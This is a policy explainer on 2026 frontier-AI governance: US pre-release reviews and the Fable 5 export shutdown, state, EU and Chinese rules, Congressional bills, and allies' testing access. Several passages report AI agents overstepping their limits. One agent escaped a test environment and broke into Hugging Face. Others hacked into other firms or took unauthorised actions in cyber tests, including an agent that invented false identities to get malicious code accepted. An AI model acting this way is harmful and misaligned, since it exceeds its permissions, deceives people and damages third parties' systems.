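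The best-supported premise is that the government has the power to shut a model down. The White House answers that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but Lutnick acted against Anthropic under export law, which the order left intact. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that an unnamed senior official described the controls to Politico as "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a request is dangerous.

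The same episode also suggests that taking part in a review may not protect a developer, since the government had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. An ordinary licence would give a company that met its conditions at least some assurance that it could keep selling its product.

According to an analysis of the order in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt. This is a good reason to doubt that officials could openly require licences. It offers less protection against informal pressure, because if a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a judge to review. When the government did issue an order in June, Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and got its public model back in 19 days, while a lawsuit could easily have taken longer.

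Reddy thinks a company is unlikely to decline the review and bet that the government would not escalate, after the supply chain designation and the June order. He also cites an assessment by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that developers will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

No leading developer is known to have refused a review under the framework, so nobody outside government knows what would happen if one did. The companies may be cooperating out of fear, but they also have other reasons. Government testers may have secret information about hacking threats, and the government is a large customer. According to Axios's source, OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order can't explain why those talks began. It may explain why OpenAI accepted the limits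 two weeks later.

The argument is most convincing for June and early July, when OpenAI and Anthropic waited for officials before widening access, and less convincing for the autumn, when OpenAI and Google appear to have chosen their own limits. However, officials could still use the export power again, and developers have to plan for that.

### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has not published the framework, so the public cannot read it to settle whether the review is voluntary. Axios reported that officials showed companies the final text at an August meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the participants are largely relying on memory. The companies at that meeting still agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

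*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for publication. Several senators had already written to the administration for information. In the conservative press, Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) criticised the secrecy and the possible delay to American developers. It wrongly described the framework itself as classified, when only the tests and the threshold are.

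Part of the worry is favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart. The Republicans could then use a stronger model for their campaign. The president could also hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center also fears that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

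The Center offers no evidence that any of these hypothetical cases has happened. It also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the June action may have been legitimate. It objects that outsiders cannot check the government's reasons. If officials rejected a company as a security risk, nobody outside the process could tell whether they were acting on good intelligence or a political grudge. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the same complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview: "No law. No process. No oversight."

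Classifying the tests makes sense for security, because it keeps developers from gaming them and hostile governments from studying them. Naming the early users might also help hackers find accounts with access to a powerful model.

These reasons do not apply to practical matters, such as what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision. In October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed other unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

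Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which the tests stay classified but officials publish a general screen, based on computing power or capabilities, and update it over time. If the screen covered every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers of those models would know to expect a review, and the NSA could then use its secret tests to decide whether each model was dangerous. This screen would catch some harmless models and might miss a small one that was unusually good at hacking, so officials would still need a way to add exceptions.

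A public screen would not prevent favouritism in the choice of partners. To guard against it, officials could publish the names of the early users and the reasons for choosing them once the model was generally available. The names would be much less useful to hackers by then, since anyone could use the public version, though officials might still need to withhold the names of organisations that kept a version with fewer safeguards.

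## What do laws and written commitments require, and who can block a release?

In 2026 the US government influenced releases through requests and one emergency export order, not through AI legislation. Several American states have laws that make AI developers publish information but don't give anyone the power to block a release. The European Union's rules let it make a company withdraw a model, and China's rules require registration before a public launch.

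### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's cancelled order. Developers that also earn more than $500 million a year have the heaviest duties.

These large developers must publish a framework, a written plan for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new model. They must report a serious incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

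A company must also follow its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing any model that can design a new pathogen, and the company releases one anyway, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company writes the framework, and the state can't impose a stricter limit. The company could therefore have chosen a looser limit at the start, or loosened it before the release and published its reasons within 30 days.

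New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works much like California's law, but its usual deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

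Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the duties start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. The auditors examine whether a company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but they do not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

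TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) also reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for the rest of the country, so the three laws together work almost like a national standard.

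The California and New York laws may still miss some warning signs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a federal draft of June 2026, which would have made companies report some incidents that had not yet caused harm. The state definitions generally require actual death, injury or loss, but they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control, which the federal draft left out.

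### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a company puts on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All developers must respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the American states' figure. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

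These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

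No EU official has to approve a model before its release. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each of their riskiest models around the time of release, which leaves officials little time to react before the public gets the model. The Commission's strongest power, removing a model from the European market, therefore works mainly after a release. The Commission could remove a hosted model this way, but not open weights that people have already downloaded.

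### China

China controls the launch of public generative AI services. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion has had to assess its security and register it. This rule covers almost every public chatbot. The company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and waits for registration before launching. Officials can test the service and ask about its training data and algorithms.

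A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, sets out the tests. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and when it samples 1,000 of them, the model must answer at least 900 acceptably. The company must also have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those the company samples.

Most of these tests cover what the model writes. The standard's list of risks starts with content that threatens state power or national unity, followed by discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could pass even if it were very good at finding software flaws. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses only internally, so while China strictly controls public chatbots, these rules do not require a licence to train dangerous models.

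### Who holds which power

| Power | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Emergency office receives incident reports and risk summaries | Financial Services office receives disclosures and incident reports | Emergency agency and attorney general receive incident reports and audits | Commission can demand documents | Internet regulator can demand details of data and algorithms |
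| Require testing | No set tests; developers must describe their own | No set tests; developers must describe their own | No set tests; annual audit of compliance | Developers must test the riskiest models; Commission can run its own tests | Companies must test before launch; officials can test too |
| Delay a release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No advance approval | Internet regulator, by withholding registration |
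| Withdraw a model | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Commission, after a release | Internet regulator can suspend the service |
| Punish a breach | Attorney general: up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Regulators: warnings, suspension and penalties under other laws |

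For a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. Illinois could fine the same company $3 million for a repeated violation, which is about half an hour's revenue. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity than on fines.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead, which argues that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups. The text in the Federal Register (2025) uses several kinds of pressure:

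- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies must consider whether to withhold grants from states that enforce such laws.
- Two federal regulators must consider whether existing federal powers override state AI laws.

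The order cannot repeal a state law. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also said "an executive order can't block states". A federal law can override a state law, and a court can strike one down. The order's most direct threat to California's law is its instruction to look for state laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information.

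By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the administration's arguments. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had challenged a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, but Colorado replaced it with a milder one before any ruling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement saying that such laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

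Political pressure has stopped at least one state bill. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that a bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois passed its law five months after the letter.

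The industry's best argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with many different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025 and estimated that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of that figure is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumed. Frontier developers also face far fewer than 131 sets of duties, since the three frontier laws apply to only a few companies and are very similar.

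### The White House Accord

The administration has responded to the risks with a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents from several companies hacked into other firms.

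NDTV Profit (2026) lists four layers of control that each company agreed to adopt:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

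The Accord gives neither the auditors nor the government power to stop a release, and it sets no penalties. It also does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. It says it may "make sense" to turn the steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start".

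On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor models for unexpected access to computer systems. CNA (2026) reported that by 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for internal controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The auditors should therefore start work a month before the standards are due.

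A public promise can have some legal force. The FTC can sue companies that deceive customers, so it might sue a developer that falsely announced a clean audit. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic might also sue over a false statement. But these laws punish lying, and a company could honestly report that a lenient auditor had approved weak controls.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. By early December 2026 it had three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

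Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the oldest bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It developed from a 269-page draft they had published in June. Like the state laws, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later substantial modifications, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would review how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model if the developer created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

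Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills because it would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use.

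| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No routine approval; the secretary can act against an imminent catastrophe | Required before release | Models must meet government standards; the secretary can block a release |
| Evaluators | Licensed private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Liability | Civil or criminal penalties for disobeying the government (July version) | No special liability rule reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; civil penalties |
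| Sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte has not joined the revised version | Schiff | Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Status in early December 2026 | July version in a House committee; Trahan is revising it | Newly introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could matter as much as the testing. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reorganise its warehouse records, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to get missing data. Today the supplier would probably have to prove that the developer or the customer had been careless. Under the bill, it could hold the developer responsible for an action that nobody intended. Developers would have a financial reason to prevent such accidents, even those the government's tests missed.

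Liability rules are hard to write because a customer may have given the agent reckless instructions or switched off a safeguard, and a court would have to divide the blame. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly calls liability the hardest part of another proposal to pin down, and the part that would give the other duties consequences.

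Unlike the summer's proposals, none of the three bills would override stricter state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Bullock (2026) judged that this made an otherwise good draft harmful on balance. The July bill still barred states from adding duties on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws.

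Courts might struggle to tell which law is stricter. If a state required reports within 24 hours but covered only deaths, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but covered every break-in, each law would protect the public better in some cases.

Unless they pass in the next few weeks, all three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. About 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join every Democrat.

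Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of it would not take effect for another 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed it in March 2027, the main duties would begin in September 2028.

### Regulating companies or models

Lawmakers disagree about whether rules should apply to individual models or to the companies that develop them. A model-based rule, such as the MONITOR Act's licence for each model, depends on whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need tests or a licence. A company-based rule, which the policy analyst Dean Ball prefers, covers how a developer trains, protects and uses all its models.

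The state laws combine the two, with awkward results. California's law covers a company that earns $200 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but exempts it from the safety framework requirement because it earns too little. The law doesn't cover a company that earns $10 billion a year and uses a better technique to train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations. The EU's lower threshold would cover both models, along with many less dangerous ones.

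Licensing each model gives officials a clear point at which to intervene and lets them test the actual product instead of reading a company's plans. Testing matters because even a developer with excellent procedures can make a dangerous model by mistake. But a licence that applies only at release does not cover what happens before it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent was using two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A rule on public releases would not have covered the prototype.

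Two days later, House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system and fine it up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether it would cover the kind of incident that prompted it.

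This case supports rules that apply to a company's internal work, such as the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use, which would reach furthest into a developer's business. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of research. Officials could use these powers to effectively ban a company from fully automating its AI research, long before there was any product to license.

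### Private auditors or a public agency

Supporters of private auditing argue that a government agency can't keep up with the technology. The non-profit Fathom (2026) wants licensed organisations to compete to develop better tests, with the government setting the goal and cancelling the licence of any auditor whose work fails. Under that system, Congress would not have to write into law a testing method that would go out of date. Private firms could also pay specialists more than a federal agency can.

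When developers choose and pay their own auditors, competition can reward leniency, because an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the contract to a more lenient one. The government could reduce this risk by assigning auditors or paying them from a common fund. Illinois requires auditors to have no financial conflicts, but its large developers still hire their own auditors.

The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might test them faster and more independently than a new industry of auditors could. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer says private testers also lack security clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that his American AI Security Act, introduced with a Republican on 10 November, would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA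 before release. The review could last 30 days, plus a 30-day extension. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

This default protects companies from endless delay, but it makes the review only as strong as the agency's staff. CAISI, with its budget of $10 million, could hardly test every new model from five companies and inspect their internal work. Private auditors could sensibly handle routine checks of company procedures, leaving government testers the questions that need secret information. Congress would have to fund those testers before making their approval compulsory. Otherwise, safe models would be held up waiting for review, and dangerous ones would be released when the deadline expired.

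### How independent could a regulator be?

Many people would trust a regulator more if the president could not fire its leaders over an unwelcome decision. Congress used to give some agencies this protection. The FTC's founding law, for example, allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing her of any of these, and she sued. The government argued that the Constitution gives the president control over officials who carry out the law, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court sided with Trump. Congress can still create an AI commission with fixed terms and members from both parties, but it probably can't stop a president from removing members for refusing to approve a favoured company's model or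 for approving a disfavoured company's model.

The ruling changes little for the three main bills, because they put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already fire at will. It mainly rules out the alternative of a regulator independent of the president. Supporters of presidential control say this lets voters hold a president responsible for a regulator's mistakes. The risk is that the White House can remove officials quickly, as it did with CAISI's director in April.

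In July the administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to a Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues summarise. FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The president does not appoint its board, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overturn its decisions. An AI watchdog would need similar supervision to be lawful, so the president would still have indirect influence over it. The AI industry might also gain direct influence over the watchdog.

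Congress can still limit favouritism by other means. It could write the safety standard into the law, set deadlines, require published reasons for every refusal and let developers appeal to a court. An official who blocked a model for political reasons would then have to defend the decision with evidence. State attorneys general, whom the president can't dismiss, could enforce stricter state laws alongside the federal one.

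### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation along with Anthropic's own pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) sets out its main points. Developers would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside companies. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

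Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small rivals can. Amodei says Anthropic already does many of the things he proposes. That may be a sign of sincerity, but it also means that requiring them would cost Anthropic less than its competitors.

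Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives the charge some support. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under current law. If so, the company privately asked for lighter rules than its public warnings implied, although the November plan is considerably stricter.

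The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would bind the leading companies first, because they have the most powerful models to build on, and it would give slower rivals time to catch up. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier and had a strong reason to keep its lead. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as the state laws do through revenue thresholds.

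Trump has made almost the opposite criticism. When Amodei and other AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, he wrote that strong regulation would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule could not both secure large companies' dominance and ruin them, though it could cost them money while protecting them from smaller competitors.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI that people cannot control. Amodei rejects a ban or a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. His waiting period carries a smaller version of that risk. If Chinese developers were six months behind and ignored the rule, a single 90-day wait could erase up to half of American companies' lead.

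## What access do other countries have?

Most foreign customers can use the public versions of American models, but few can get the non-public ones. For example, customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy Claude Fable 5.1 when it launched in September 2026, but Anthropic supplied the less restricted Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, tbreak reported. Allied governments that want to test a model before its release rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and the US government interfered with that access twice in 2026.

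### Early access for allies

Britain has had the most early access. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and found it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June. A minister told the House of Lords that only a few organisations had that opportunity, and that the government had used the results to advise companies and regulators on their defences (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

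Britain could test the models but had no power over their release. In the same debate, a member of the Lords said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that might reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The member wanted a law allowing the institute to delay or prevent a launch. The minister did not promise one and preferred to leave AI risks to each industry's existing regulators.

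The institute's findings can still change a model. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had given government researchers access at several stages of development and had used their findings to improve its defences. Early access matters even for a model that the public will soon be able to use, because after launch attackers can find flaws too.

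Other allies wanted to use the models for their own defence. Axios reported that OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes partners in April to get their staff vetted and signed up for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, adding organisations from more than 15 countries.

The European Union waited longer for access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the European Commission asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. Later that month, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. Some reports in June already listed the agency as a user, but it did not receive Mythos 5 until September, after months of talks about how it could use the model (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)).

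### The June shutdown abroad

The export order of 12 June made no exception for allies. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission opened its own talks with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access without the US government's agreement.

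European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). At that point Americans had lost access to the models too, although the order targeted only foreigners. US and foreign users were first treated differently in practice two weeks later, when Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

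European politicians with very different views backed calls for AI sovereignty, which usually means that a country or region controls enough of its own AI to withstand a foreign cutoff. They included Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, the developer that already supplies the French armed forces.

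Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies in France a few days after the shutdown. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order.

Later that month The National asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, the administration's effort to build a US-led AI coalition. A representative replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", but did not say what access coalition members would keep in the next emergency.

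### Do allies have to wait for the American review?

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the US government a covered model up to 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners". If an allied testing institute counts as a trusted partner, the US government would see the model first. But participation is voluntary, and the White House has not published the framework that might define how the order applies to foreign governments. The best public evidence is what officials and companies did in September and October.

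On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

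Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

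A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Yet the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Both accounts could be true if the Americans had finished reviewing Astra first, in which case the policy would delay foreign tests rather than forbid them.

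A country that has to wait for US officials to finish testing a model may not have time to test it before release. Suppose a developer gives a model to US officials on 1 September and plans to launch it on 1 October. If the officials finish on 28 September, the British institute has three days left. It could buy access to the public version after the launch, but it might not get the version with reduced safeguards that testers need, and the developer would have no time to fix any problems the institute found before release.

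Another possible reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 is concern about incidents in the institute's cyber tests, though the company did not give this as its reason. In August the institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during the tests, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its controls. However, concern about one laboratory's controls would not explain why every foreign organisation went without the model.

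On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute had kept its access to the most powerful models before their release. He named only one of the models being tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the US government and developers, including at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treated the news as an American reversal, although British ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access.

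| Model | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it | Offered access in late May; talks continued |
| Mythos 5, June | Tested it before release | Began testing it in September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before release | No access when it received Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested it before release | Access about a week after launch |
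| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Testing it by 12 October | Not publicly known |

Access also depends on the developer's own choices. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week but didn't get a Mythos model until five months after Anthropic's first announcement, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. The American restrictions explain only part of that wait. The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August and had said it would demand access to models if necessary. The Commission did not say whether this had influenced Anthropic.

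### Building a testing institute

Germany decided on 8 June 2026, four days before the shutdown, to create an AI security institute. LawAI (2026) describes it as a virtual organisation for now, which draws staff and expertise from the federal cybersecurity office and the agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks. A small core of staff was working by early August and had begun technical exchanges with Britain, France and the EU's AI Office. The government has not settled the institute's full remit, legal form or location.

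Proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the British institute's £66 million. Much of the money would have to go to staff. Ordinary German public-sector salaries are far below what AI companies pay, so LawAI suggests making the institute a state-owned company that can set its own pay.

Developers could also be reluctant to cooperate with the institute because of the agencies behind it. The network regulator helps enforce the AI Act in Germany, so a developer that voluntarily showed the institute a flaw might worry that the regulator would use the information to seek action against it in Brussels. LawAI therefore proposes that the institute give regulators general findings about AI risks but not confidential information about particular developers.

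An institute lets a government judge a model's dangers for itself and learn what to defend against, without having to rely on reports from the developer or the US government. But it can't make a foreign company hand over an unreleased model, and it doesn't help the hospitals and businesses that lose a service in a shutdown. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing. This would strengthen Britain's position with companies that want British customers, but it might also lead them to launch later in Britain or not at all.

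### Training domestic models

Britain has committed £1.6 billion to its own AI industry: £500 million for investment in AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. The government does not aim to replace every American product. The minister Liz Kendall said that Britain wanted to become an indispensable partner and that sovereignty did not mean isolation. On this view, other countries would hesitate to cut Britain off if they needed its technology. The plan would take years to give Britain this leverage, and would work only if Britain made something the United States could not easily replace.

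Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wants a British model instead. He told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from bodies such as the BBC and the weather service. But training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A model built for a few million pounds could be useful for public services, and nobody in Washington could withdraw it. It would be unlikely, though, to match Mythos at finding software flaws.

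A group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced a more ambitious project, which it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. RUSI also lists regional efforts such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Sarvam in South Asia. These projects can serve languages and institutions that American developers neglect, which matters more to many users than a top score in mathematics.

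A country with its own national model still depends on whoever supplies the equipment it runs on. If the country trains the model on American chips in an American company's data centre, the United States could still restrict later chip supplies or access to the cloud service. France has more control under its arrangement with Mistral because its military runs the models on French infrastructure.

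### Asking for guarantees

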